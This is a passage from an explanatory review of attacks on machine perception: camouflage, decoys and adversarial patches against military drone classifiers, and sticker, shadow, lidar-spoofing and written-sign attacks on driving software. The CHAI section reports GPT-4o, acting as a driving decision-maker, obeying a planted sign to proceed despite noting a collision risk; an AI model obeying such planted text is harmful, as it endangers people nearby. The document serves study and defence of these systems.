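| General knowledge | Nothing |

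Encryption might have kept the Molniya's target list from the investigators, at least for a while. But a drone has to decrypt its own software to use it, so the means to decrypt it are usually on board. Delay can still help. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a software update takes hours, so an opponent who needs months to get into a drone's computer may be studying a version no longer in use.

In FCW (2017), a magazine about US government technology, the security researcher Tudor Dumitras said that attacking a machine learning system would be "challenging" if the adversary could not query it and lacked its training set, design and implementation. Few systems in use can meet all of those conditions. Public chatbots are built to be queried, and a drone may meet all the conditions only until one crashes and an adversary recovers it.

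A system's own operators also need to know its weaknesses, so the weaknesses can't be kept secret from them. Roper said that the Air Force would have to train operators about those weaknesses before taking AI onto the battlefield. Information taught to a whole air force is hard to keep secret.

### What partial knowledge is worth

Zhang and colleagues measured how much an attacker loses when the defender does keep something secret. They trained a simple neural network to sort CIFAR-10, a 2009 collection of small pictures in ten categories, and it got 73 per cent right. They then attacked it with a 2014 method that alters the pixels slightly, in the direction that increases the network's error. An attacker needs a network to calculate those changes. One who doesn't have the real network trains a substitute and hopes that pictures that fool the substitute will also fool the original, in which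 case the attack is said to *transfer*.

The researchers ran five versions of the attack, giving the attacker different information each time.

| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the network's internal numbers | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
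| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

The fully informed attacker made the classifier slightly less accurate than random guessing, which would be right 10 per cent of the time with ten categories. The attacker who knew neither the data nor the architecture did 85 per cent as much damage (55 points out of 65). Knowing only the data added two points, knowing only the architecture added three, and knowing both added eight. Gaps of two or three points on one small network may be chance, and Zhang and colleagues caution that results may vary. They recommend that the US Defense Department run similar tests on the models it uses.

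They also repeated the least informed attack after heavily blurring the attacker's training pictures to make them less like the defender's. The classifier's accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 per cent. But even this attacker knew what the classifier was for and had pictures to train a substitute on. An army that has read the target list on a captured drone and has plenty of its own footage is in roughly the same position.

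Secrecy did make more work for the attacker, since an attacker without the data has to find, label and check a new set. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise defenders to protect their training data and model details, even though both 8 and 18 per cent would be low enough to disrupt a military operation.

Two further defences had drawbacks. The first divided the training data among several models and deployed one, which could be replaced if somebody stole its parameters. With three models, each had only a third of the data, and the least informed attack reduced accuracy to 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. The second defence scrambled the pixels before the network received them. This made attacks much less effective whatever the attacker knew, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 20 per cent.

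This evidence applies to validity limits only by analogy. RAND's experiment tested small calculated changes to simple digital pictures, not fog, somersaults or striped trucks, and the attacks worked much less well when the same team filmed printed patterns from a real drone. The analogy is plausible because networks trained for the same job tend to make similar mistakes, which is also why a substitute is useful. Two armies that train drones to find trucks in the same country will probably collect similar pictures and leave out similar conditions, so each could learn something about where the other's drones fail by testing its own. But an opponent who guesses the wrong untested condition may gain nothing by creating it, whereas an attack calculated on a rough substitute still did a lot of damage in RAND's experiment.

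In this experiment, partial knowledge gave the attacker most of the benefit of full knowledge. A developer who keeps both the data and the design secret should therefore still expect capable attacks.

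## What has been seen in war and in military trials?

At the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with bold white stripes began circulating on Telegram and other social media. Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, writes that the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported one on 30 May. By 1 June the photographs showed Ural and KamAZ trucks with at least two patterns. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, describes one pattern as roughly straight zebra stripes and another as a leaf-like swirl. The paint covered most of each vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

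At the time, Ukraine was stepping up drone attacks on supply vehicles as far as 200 kilometres behind the front, using drones that included the Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000. According to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, the Hornet reportedly lets an operator choose an object, which the software may have flagged, and then completes the attack by itself. One person could therefore supervise several drones searching the roads at once. Nobody can watch every camera closely, so the software's ability to pick out trucks is important.

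Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer look like the classifier's training images. A person can still recognize them easily. Humphreys also expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted trucks. The Russians can then change the pattern, and the developers have to collect new images and retrain the classifier.

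The stripes work differently from the "dazzle" paint of First World War ships, to which press accounts compare them. Submarine crews had to estimate a ship's speed and heading by eye before firing, and dazzle paint made that harder. Modern recognition software doesn't rely on those estimates, as Khomenko notes.

Developers could try to solve the problem by making the classifier accept a wider range of vehicles as military trucks, but this could endanger civilians. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that developers who train a system to find military buses don't want it to include school buses. Ukraine's drones look for targets on roads that soldiers and civilians share, so a classifier that accepts more unusual vehicles as targets may also flag more civilian ones. Opponents can exploit developers' caution, because a narrow target category leaves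 more ways for a real target to fall outside it.

A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that supports military inventions, told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting too. He would not discuss specifics.

### Does the paint work?

A Russian military blogger doubted that breaking up a truck's silhouette would affect the algorithms in modern attack drones, but added that only combat would show whether it did (Modern Ghana, *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, 2026, reposted from France 24). Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in an interview that the zebra paint would in no way prevent his unit from burning the trucks (UNITED24 Media, *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, 2026). He gave no figures, and a wartime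 commander would probably say this whether or not it was true.

One reason for doubt is that, according to Brave1's spokesman, a human always authorises a strike. But authorisation protects better against attacking the wrong thing than against missing a target, because an operator can refuse to attack a bus that the software flags but may never look at the part of the picture where it has missed a striped truck. Newdick therefore suggests that the paint is meant to prevent detection while a drone is searching on its own, rather than to save a truck that somebody has already selected.

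That benefit disappears if a person looks at the video, because white stripes are much easier to see than dark green paint. Newdick adds that Ukraine could train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warned in the France 24 article that training a system too aggressively on one pattern could make it flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building.

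Thermal cameras are another reason for doubt. They detect heat from engines and bodies, and Marijan said the paint would offer very little protection if Ukrainian drones relied mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, was less definite, saying the result would depend on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, how the drone combines its cameras, and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

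General progress in AI doesn't settle the question either. The best vision models of late 2026 would probably recognise a striped truck, but a $6,000 drone presumably carries a much smaller model on a much cheaper computer.

Videos of burning trucks would not show whether the paint works, because a drone films the trucks it finds, and nobody may ever know about the ones it misses. Even a video of a direct hit on a striped truck would not show whether the software or the operator spotted it. A useful test would run the same software on painted and unpainted trucks at the same distances and in the same light, and count how many of each it found. Ukraine may well have done this, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

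### From June to December

Later reports covered the contest in general more than the trucks. In July, UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note from Humphreys's laboratory, pointed to an article in *The Economist* on the "brittleness" of machine vision, its dependence on very specific features of an object. According to the note, remote operators still flew battlefield drones, but AI would probably take over more of the work and such tricks would probably become more common.

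Ukraine also opened up more of the data that developers need for retraining. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to the platform by June. The ministry's description focuses on aerial targets, and data on those would not help a model find trucks. A second collection, Avengers Labs, is more relevant because it includes tanks, artillery and other ground targets. Janes (2026) reported that Britain signed an agreement on 24 August that gives it access to Avengers Labs for training AI models.

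Such collections could shorten the useful life of a new pattern. To protect many trucks, Russia has to paint many, and Ukrainian drones then film more of them, which provides more training data. Developers can also add stripes to trucks in computer-generated images instead of waiting for photographs, although Newdick says it is unclear how hard it would be to keep up with an endless supply of patterns.

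If the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin's team did run a captured Hornet's software in simulated missions, it could also have tested striped trucks that way, but he is not reported to have said that it did.

### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried something similar with its bombers. Around August 2023, old tyres appeared on their wings and bodies, and a satellite photograph from 28 August shows tyres on a Tu-95 at Engels air base. Observers were puzzled at first. *The War Zone* suggested that the tyres would confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones with *image-matching* seekers, which compare the camera's view with a stored picture of the target.

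Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported this explanation in September 2024. She called tyres on aircraft a "classic unclassified example" and said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above with tyres on its wings. She was speaking about AI models and their data in general. Newdick also reports her concern that programmers could spend a lot of time on one pattern and gain very little once a new one appeared.

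*The War Zone* treats Moore's remarks as confirmation of its theory. They are good evidence that US officials had seen vision models fail on such pictures, or at least believed that they would. But they don't establish that tyres ever saved a bomber, since the quoted remarks give no failure rate and identify no missile that missed. Her example also concerns computer vision models in general, and a seeker that matches stored images need not contain a trained classifier. Tyres might defeat such a seeker just by making the bomber look unlike its reference picture.

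### Decoys exploit what a classifier has learned

A decoy makes something harmless look like a familiar target, whereas stripes and tyres make a real target look unfamiliar. The classifier can be well within the conditions it was validated for and respond exactly as its developers trained it to. RFE/RL gives a simple example from Russian bases, where crews have painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on the ground in the hope that missiles would hit empty concrete.

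Decoys are also much better documented than striped paint, at least as a way of wasting ammunition. The main example in Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) is the unarmed drones that Russia has sent with its armed Shaheds since 2024. The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya both look enough like a Shahed on radar that defenders treat them as threats. According to media reports, these decoys made up about half of the drones in some attacks. Maurin says they cost under $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

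A defender who fires a $1 million missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 100 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine responded by building cheaper interceptors, including the $2,500 Sting, which costs a quarter as much as the decoy. Neither calculation depends on AI, because the decoys drain defences whether a person or a classifier mistakes them for Shaheds.

In January 2025, Maurin made a fake radio call from a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, pretending to be in a trench that his side wasn't sure it still held. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out to check, along with an unarmed third person who was apparently a prisoner. The Russians had listened to the call and, by coming out, revealed that they held the trench. Maurin later founded Fog Defence, which makes and sells electronic decoys.

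He argues that armies should now aim such deception at the enemy's whole automated chain of sensors, classifiers and decisions. But he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", because his radio call deceived humans. He would have commercial reasons to claim more, so the admission deserves some weight. He also expects a new decoy to have an advantage only at first, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake. Even a decoy the system rejects may take up some of an analyst's time.

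More training helps with both tricks. A classifier can learn to recognise a striped truck by ignoring the stripes, but to reject a wooden Shahed it has to find a difference that distinguishes the copy from the original, and its sensors may not record one. If a sensor records the same data for both, no classifier that uses only that sensor can tell them apart.

### RAND's flights over a Jeep

The RAND study by Zhang and colleagues is one of the few public attempts to test attacks on aerial recognition outdoors. It tested *adversarial patches*, printed patterns that an attacker calculates to disrupt a particular model. The team drove a Jeep around a remote property with desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. Some runs had patches on the Jeep or on the ground along its route, and others had none.

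The researchers assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the three models that analysed the video. When they added the patches to pictures digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three. Printed patches were much less effective. At around 100 feet they could keep a model from outlining the Jeep correctly, and in one example the model treated the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet the effect disappeared because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

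Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks of this kind, meant to hide objects, pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Patches might have to be as large as football fields to work against aircraft watching from far away, which would rule them out for moving vehicles. The attacker also can't control the angle or distance from which the defender films.

The researchers add a calculation that is less convincing. At 30 frames a second, they argue, a patch that fooled the model in 99 per cent of frames would still let it identify the vehicle correctly about once every 3.3 seconds:

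1 ÷ (30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 seconds

That should be enough to follow the vehicle, but the calculation assumes, as the researchers acknowledge, that mistakes in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames are almost identical, so a model that misses a vehicle in one will probably miss it in the next. The 1 per cent of frames in which the model detects the vehicle might cluster around changes of angle, with long gaps between clusters. A tracker could still use these detections, but they wouldn't reliably come every 3.3 seconds.

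The study's main result doesn't show that striped trucks are harmless. Zhang and colleagues tested precise patterns, which stopped working once the camera couldn't resolve them. The Russian trucks are covered in crude patterns, and an attack drone has to come close to its target. The study also found that simpler ways of hiding are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than calculated attacks, and paint that merely looks unfamiliar is one of them.

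In an experiment with recorded voices, a program that identified speakers of Mandarin was right 82 per cent of the time on normal recordings. A sophisticated attack, worked out by calculation, reduced this to 70 per cent, while the most damaging of three crude distortions reduced it to 32 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the crude distortions, because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool programs that transcribe speech, not ones that identify speakers. Even so, an opponent who could do more damage with a crude distortion would have little reason to attempt the sophisticated attack.

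The study also gives a rare measurement of how much performance retraining can restore. The team trained a model to find and name vehicles in radar images, and it scored 57 out of 100 on a combined measure of both tasks. When they added simulated bright reflections to the vehicles, the score fell to 32. After retraining on such images, it rose to 56. This supports Humphreys's view that one disguise can soon stop working, although the researchers retested only the same disguise, not variations like those that beat the repaired KataGo.

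Developers can't retrain a system to counter a trick until someone notices it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that working out a countermeasure takes days to weeks, but detection time varies greatly and depends partly on luck. An attack that makes a system miss things is especially hard to notice because it raises no alarm. The striped trucks were unusual because people photographed them and discussed the tactic within days.

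### Combining several sensors

Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining different kinds of sensor, a technique called *sensor fusion*. A printed pattern that fools a camera doesn't fool radar, and equipment that picks up radio signals doesn't depend on either kind of imaging. They base this recommendation on how the sensors work and on an accident investigation. They did not test a combined system in the flights over the Jeep.

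How much fusion helps depends on how the system combines the sensors' results. In an invented example, paint makes a camera miss 90 per cent of trucks, a thermal camera misses 10 per cent, and each wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless vehicles. If their mistakes are independent, the results are as follows. The pattern holds more generally.

| How the system decides to flag a vehicle | Painted trucks missed | Harmless vehicles flagged |
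|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera alone | 90% | 5% |
| Thermal camera alone | 10% | 5% |
| Either camera detects a target | 9% | 9.75% |
| Both cameras detect a target | 91% | 0.25% |

If one camera's detection is enough to flag a vehicle, painting the trucks achieves almost nothing, but the system flags nearly twice as many harmless vehicles, and a decoy has to fool only one camera. If both cameras must agree, false alarms become rare, but an opponent can hide a truck by fooling whichever camera is easier to fool. Developers of a weapon have a strong reason to require agreement because a false alarm may lead to an attack on civilians. For a system that only warns sentries, accepting a detection from either camera makes more sense.

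Sensors also may not fail independently. Zhang and colleagues cite the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, in which, by their account, two of the car's three kinds of sensor failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. A majority vote among the three would have given the wrong answer. The software also changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. They therefore recommend that a system combining several sensors keep following an object even when its label keeps changing. For a painted truck, that would mean tracking a large, warm object moving along a road before the software has decided what it is.

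### A missile detector that was confident and wrong

The US Air Force has described a large failure that happened without an opponent. In December 2021, Defense One reported that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, had discussed an experimental target-recognition program. Its developers had trained it on images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it images of several missiles from another sensor, which looked almost straight down. Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time but 90 per cent confident in its answers. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

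The figure comes from a general's spoken summary, so it isn't clear how many images the Air Force used or what counted as a correct answer. The change would be modest for a human analyst, who can usually recognise a missile from above after learning what one looks like from the side. An opponent hiding a missile can't choose the angle of a satellite's camera, but if they knew which angles the developers had left out, they could work out when the program was least likely to detect it.

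The confidence figure is as worrying as the accuracy, because a system that refers cases to a human only when its confidence is low would rarely have done so. The National Academies warned the Air Force of this general problem in 2023, writing that AI models cannot robustly detect whether data lie outside their training distribution.

RAND's flights are a counterexample. None of the three models had a category for Jeeps, and two had been trained on satellite pictures of towns and suburbs rather than deserts. One often labelled the Jeep a building. Yet without patches, all three located it as an object in most frames. How much a wrong label matters depends on the task. An analyst could still use the detection to find the Jeep, but a drone that attacks only vehicles would let it escape.

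### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon's main policy on weapons that select and attack targets is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version calls for tests to show that such weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. These countermeasures include cheap ones, such as painting a truck, as well as jamming and hacking.

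The Pentagon's director of operational testing has to evaluate whether the weapons that office oversees have met this standard. The passage that the National Academies quote gives the aim as "sufficient confidence that the probability and consequences of failures have been minimized", but it sets no minimum detection rate or number of disguises to try. Testers therefore have to decide which countermeasures are realistic, and perhaps few would have included striped trucks before May 2026.

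The National Academies recommend *red teams*, groups that play the enemy and look for weaknesses, much as the Squad X Marines did on their seventh day. Testers can then check a system against whatever the teams find. This is better than testing only under ordinary conditions, but the result depends on how inventive the team is and how much time it has.

The directive also requires *regression testing* after changes to a weapon's software, which means repeating earlier tests to check that an update hasn't broken something else. That is awkward when each side changes its tactics every few weeks, but skipping the tests would be risky. A developer who retrains a weapon to recognise striped trucks has to check that it still recognises plain ones and hasn't started to flag delivery vans with striped logos.

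## What has been shown against driver assistance and driverless cars?

Cars are much easier to study than weapons because researchers can rent one and drive it past an altered sign. Even so, most of the public evidence comes from research software. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, reviewed 237 papers, of which 158 dealt with computer vision in general rather than with vehicles, drones or robots.

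A successful attack on one component also does not guarantee any harm on the road, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors. In most designs, one program finds objects, and others track them, predict where they will go, plan a path and steer. These later programs can discard an early mistake or magnify it.

With *driver assistance*, a human is still in charge and may see a stop sign that the software missed. A driverless car has no such backup, but its owner is unlikely to lend it to researchers who want to test attacks on it. Researchers who study full self-driving therefore mostly use open-source programs such as Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, often in a simulator.

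### Traffic signs

By 2018, researchers had shown that printed stickers could make a recognition program misread a traffic sign. Over the next six years, only two of the main studies tried such attacks on commercial cars, and each tested a single car model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, and presented the results in February 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference.

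The researchers tested four 2023 or 2024 models from popular brands. They don't say which four, but they chose them from a list of five that includes the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry. They recreated three published attacks meant to stop a car from recognising a sign, and tried them on stop signs and 25 mph signs. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised every unaltered sign.

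The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and the research model used to calculate the stickers, trying each three times. Two combinations worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised speed-limit signs.

| Year of the attack | Success on unfamiliar research models, as originally reported | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
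|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

The attack with the best published results never worked on these cars. This qualifies the finding from RAND's experiment with small digital pictures, in which keeping the data and design secret did little to protect the classifier. The sign attacks also relied on substitute models, but they had to survive printing, changing distances and any other processing by the car's software.

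The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, because their software kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it, however long that took.

This makes hiding a sign much harder. Suppose an attack fools the software with probability x at each of m separate moments as the car approaches, and the moments are independent. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time:

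P(hide) = xᵐ

To make the car accept a false sign, it has to succeed only once:

P(false sign) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack has an independent 50 per cent chance of working at each of five moments, it has about a 3 per cent chance of hiding a sign, which requires success at all five, and about a 97 per cent chance of planting a false one, which requires success at only one. The usual scoring method averages over video frames and gives 50 per cent for both.

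Wang, Xie and colleagues rescored the three attacks with a fuller version of this calculation, this time on research models that the attacker knew completely. The 2018 attack's score fell from 57 per cent to 7, the 2019 attack's from 87 to 45, and the 2022 attack's from 48 to 5.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. One of the four cars showed no such memory, yet all six attacks on it failed. The only car fooled by an attack did have this memory. The researchers call memory one potential major factor and leave the other causes open because they could not inspect the software.

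The overall figure of 6.67 per cent is an average over combinations of sticker and car, but an opponent wouldn't choose a combination at random. Someone who knew which stickers worked on which car would use only the two combinations that succeeded in all three attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate for either could be as low as 37 per cent (the cube root of 0.05) at the usual 95 per cent confidence, which would still be an alarming rate for missing stop signs.

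The researchers told all four manufacturers about the results and agreed with them to keep the cars anonymous. They don't describe any fix that followed.

A more recent test shows that the 2018 attack still works on research models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied the attack to a real 35 mph sign and photographed it at four distances, all under five metres. Four ordinary networks read the altered sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 when trained with a new method. The paper leaves attacks adapted to the new defence for future work. KataGo's repairs also seemed effective until somebody trained a new adversary against them.

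### Lane markings and brief images

The tests on commercial cars covered only hiding signs, not planting false ones, which the cars' memory should make easier. Once the researchers allowed for memory, the 2019 attack on unfamiliar research models hid a sign 12 per cent of the time and planted one 64 per cent of the time.

That difference matters for projected or displayed images, which may last only a moment. Researchers had tried projected images against driving software well before 2025. Three of the four commercial cars kept a sign in memory after it was shown for one second, so a brief false sign might have a lasting effect. But the memory test used a genuine sign, so it doesn't show that these cars would accept a projected one.

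Lane-detection software can mistake patches of sunlight within a shadow for painted lines. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) tested this attack on several kinds of detector in simulation, on a miniature road and in a field experiment. In simulation, the false lines could lead to dangerous steering. Participants in a separate test found the patches hard to recognize as an attack, and cleaning up the camera image before analysis gave only limited protection.

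Bright patches between shadows are common on real roads, so an operational design domain (ODD) for daytime driving could not sensibly exclude them. But the evidence is weaker than the sign study's, because the driving tests used simulators and a miniature road, and a car with detailed maps or other sensors might ignore a false line.

### Distances measured by laser

Most driverless cars rely heavily on *lidar*, which measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. An attacker who shines their own pulses at the sensor may be able to hide a real object or add one that isn't there. Until recently, researchers had done this only to sensors that were stationary or moving at walking pace. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, also presented at NDSS in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues did it from the roadside to a car travelling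 at 60 km/h.

Researchers tried to hide a pedestrian from the program that finds objects in a car's lidar data. With one commercial sensor, they succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. Without interference, the program had detected the pedestrian every time at distances between 10 and 40 metres. Twenty metres is roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h, so a car that first detected the pedestrian there would have to brake instantly.

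A newer sensor, which checks whether a returning pulse is one of its own, did better. The attack worked every time beyond 40 metres, but only 50 per cent of the time at 20 to 30 metres. Even that figure may overstate the attack's effect, because the program that analysed the sensor's data missed the pedestrian 51 per cent of the time at that distance without any attack. If an attack counts as successful whenever the pedestrian goes undetected, this one did not increase the program's failures there. At 40 to 50 metres, the program normally missed the pedestrian only 30 per cent of the time, so the attack clearly made a difference.

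A human drove the car in the high-speed runs. To test self-driving, the researchers used a small development vehicle running Autoware on a private road at night. It stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car when there was no interference, but drove into the mock car at about 5 km/h when attacked. The researchers also made the vehicle stop for a wall that didn't exist.

Each experiment supplies something that the other lacks, but even together they don't demonstrate a crash at 60 km/h in a driverless car. Sato and colleagues think such a crash is very likely feasible, though they acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. Before publishing, they informed leading companies whose automated cars use lidar, but they don't describe any changes that the companies made.

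They recommend newer sensors, checks for the unnatural noise that a hiding attack produces, and slowing down when the lidar data look wrong. They think combining lidar with cameras and radar helps but is far from enough, because driverless cars depend so much on lidar and the other sensors have weaknesses too.

Some vehicles also use lidar to locate themselves by matching new scans with earlier ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) disrupted this matching in city streets and indoor spaces, where older attacks had often failed because there were many distinctive features. They also developed a defence that compares the lidar's estimate with readings from the vehicle's motion sensors. It detected the attacks accurately and reduced the resulting position error, using equipment that automated vehicles commonly have already.

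### Written instructions

Some newer driving systems use models that handle both pictures and language. Their developers hope that common sense learned from text will help in rare situations that no driving dataset covers. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) showed that the same ability can make a system obey words that someone has placed in view.

They first tested DriveLM, a research system that answers questions about a street scene before choosing what to do. Their signs changed its decision as intended in up to 81.8 per cent of cases. They then put a small robot car behind an obstacle and let a general-purpose model decide whether the car should stop or continue. The table shows how often the model chose to continue.

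| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

GPT-4o recognised the obstacle and wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but then treated a sign telling it to proceed as evidence that moving was safe. Its description of the scene was correct, so a better camera or object detector would not have helped.

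Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o's superior text recognition explains why their signs also worked better on it in scenes they had not prepared for. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests on several models, including an outdoor trial with a vehicle platform. The attacks became much less effective when the text was too small or too steeply tilted for the model to read.

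GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind the best models of late 2026, which may be better at deciding which instructions to follow. No production car was tested, and nobody has validated GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, for driving, so it has no validated limits as a driver. Research has since moved to models built for driving. *ReasonBreak* (2026) examines weaknesses in Alpamayo, a driving model that reasons about a scene before acting, and notes that earlier work on such models mainly concerned robots that handle objects.

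Developers can't tell a car to ignore all writing, because it has to read road signs and sometimes a board held up by a road worker. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the model must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation, which is much harder than recognising the words.

### Bins, mirrors and awkward driving

Driving systems can fail in conditions much more ordinary than a doctored sign. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) moved bins, benches, trees and fire hydrants around a simulated roadside, following official placement guidelines. Their search program found arrangements that made the Apollo driving system break 15 of the 24 traffic laws they could test.

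In most of these failures, the car hesitated or did not move when it should have. In one case, though, an arrangement of bins overloaded the perception software, and Apollo misidentified a red light as green. A person would see nothing suspicious in the scene, and the guidelines were written with human eyesight in mind.

Even ten permitted positions, each holding one of ten kinds of object, allow ten billion arrangements, far too many to test. The results come from one driving program in one simulator, so they don't show that Apollo's cars make the same mistakes on real streets.

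*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used another everyday item, plain mirrors, to make objects appear in or vanish from lidar data without any electronics. This disrupted Autoware's object detection and led to hazardous driving decisions, which the paper explored further in simulation. Developers have reason to test for this even if nobody attacks, because cities contain plenty of reflective glass.

Other drivers can also create the untested condition. Song, Ozmen and colleagues, in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for ways one car could make another behave dangerously while the first car obeyed the modelled traffic rules and avoided a collision. In simulations from before 2025, they found 219 successful manoeuvres against openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, and 122 against Autoware. Many were near-duplicates, so they grouped them into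 28 distinct attacks. In just under three quarters of the successful manoeuvres, the victim hit another vehicle, a person or an object.

In one example, a car in front blocked openpilot's view of a bend for about a second. Openpilot, which used only a short history of camera images, drove straight on and hit a wall. A human driver would probably have seen the bend earlier and remembered it. Three of the four commercial cars in the sign study kept a sign in memory for at least a minute, which suggests that a fairly simple design choice can matter a lot.

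*Beyond Crash* (2026) studies whether an attacker can use a second vehicle to divert an automated car to a destination the attacker has chosen, rather than make it crash. The physical trial used a small model car controlled by a research driving program, so it is weak evidence about commercial vehicles.

### Inside or outside the envelope?

Some of these studies push a system outside the conditions it was validated for, while others exploit an error within those conditions. Manufacturers rarely publish everything they tested, so the sorting in this table is a judgement.

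| Study | Condition | Relation to the validated envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | Familiar sign in daylight, with calculated stickers | Error inside |
| *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* | Sunlight and shade on a road | Mostly an error inside |
| Sun and colleagues | Ordinary objects in an unusual arrangement | Probably outside |
| Song and colleagues | Lawful driving in an unusual sequence | Probably outside |
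| *Seeing is Deceiving* | Mirrors placed to mislead the lidar | Probably outside |
| Sato and colleagues | Laser pulses aimed at the sensor | Outside |

The bins and the manoeuvres best illustrate how an ODD differs from a validated envelope. City streets with bins are well within the conditions engineers design a driverless car for, but this particular arrangement of bins is outside the validated envelope because nobody has tested anything close enough to it. A monitor that checked only the written limits, such as road type, weather and speed, would report that everything was normal.

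The stickers placed on real signs as adversarial examples are a harder case. The errors they cause count as inside the envelope because the sign, the light and the road are otherwise ordinary. Random stickers covering the same area would be a fairer test of whether the car can handle damaged signs.

### Has anyone done this on a public road?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously using altered signs, false lane markings, lidar spoofing or written commands to make a car misread a public road. The researchers worked on private roads, at closed sites and in simulators. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) likewise presents attacks with written commands as something to prepare for, rather than something that has already happened.

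People have deliberately interfered with driverless cars in cruder ways, such as by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet to make one stop. Other drivers have also caused trouble without apparent malice. Song and colleagues describe a Tesla on Autopilot that steered off the road when another vehicle passed it inconsiderately, and the driver had to take over.

The lack of confirmed attacks is somewhat reassuring, given how many cars with driver assistance are on the road. Someone who wants to cause a crash also has simpler methods, such as removing a stop sign. But a successful deception could be hard to recognise afterwards. A car's records might show that it missed a sign without showing why, and a shadow or bin used to deceive it would look accidental.

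### The gap between two standards

Two international standards divide up the problem, and deliberate deception doesn't fit either very well. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the *safety of the intended functionality*, which includes cases where nothing has broken but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. It also covers mistakes that users could reasonably be expected to make, but excludes cybersecurity threats.

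ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers the cybersecurity of a car's electrical and electronic systems. It requires manufacturers to identify what they need to protect, work out how somebody might attack it, estimate the harm and the difficulty of an attack, and decide what to do. It does not prescribe any particular technology or test.

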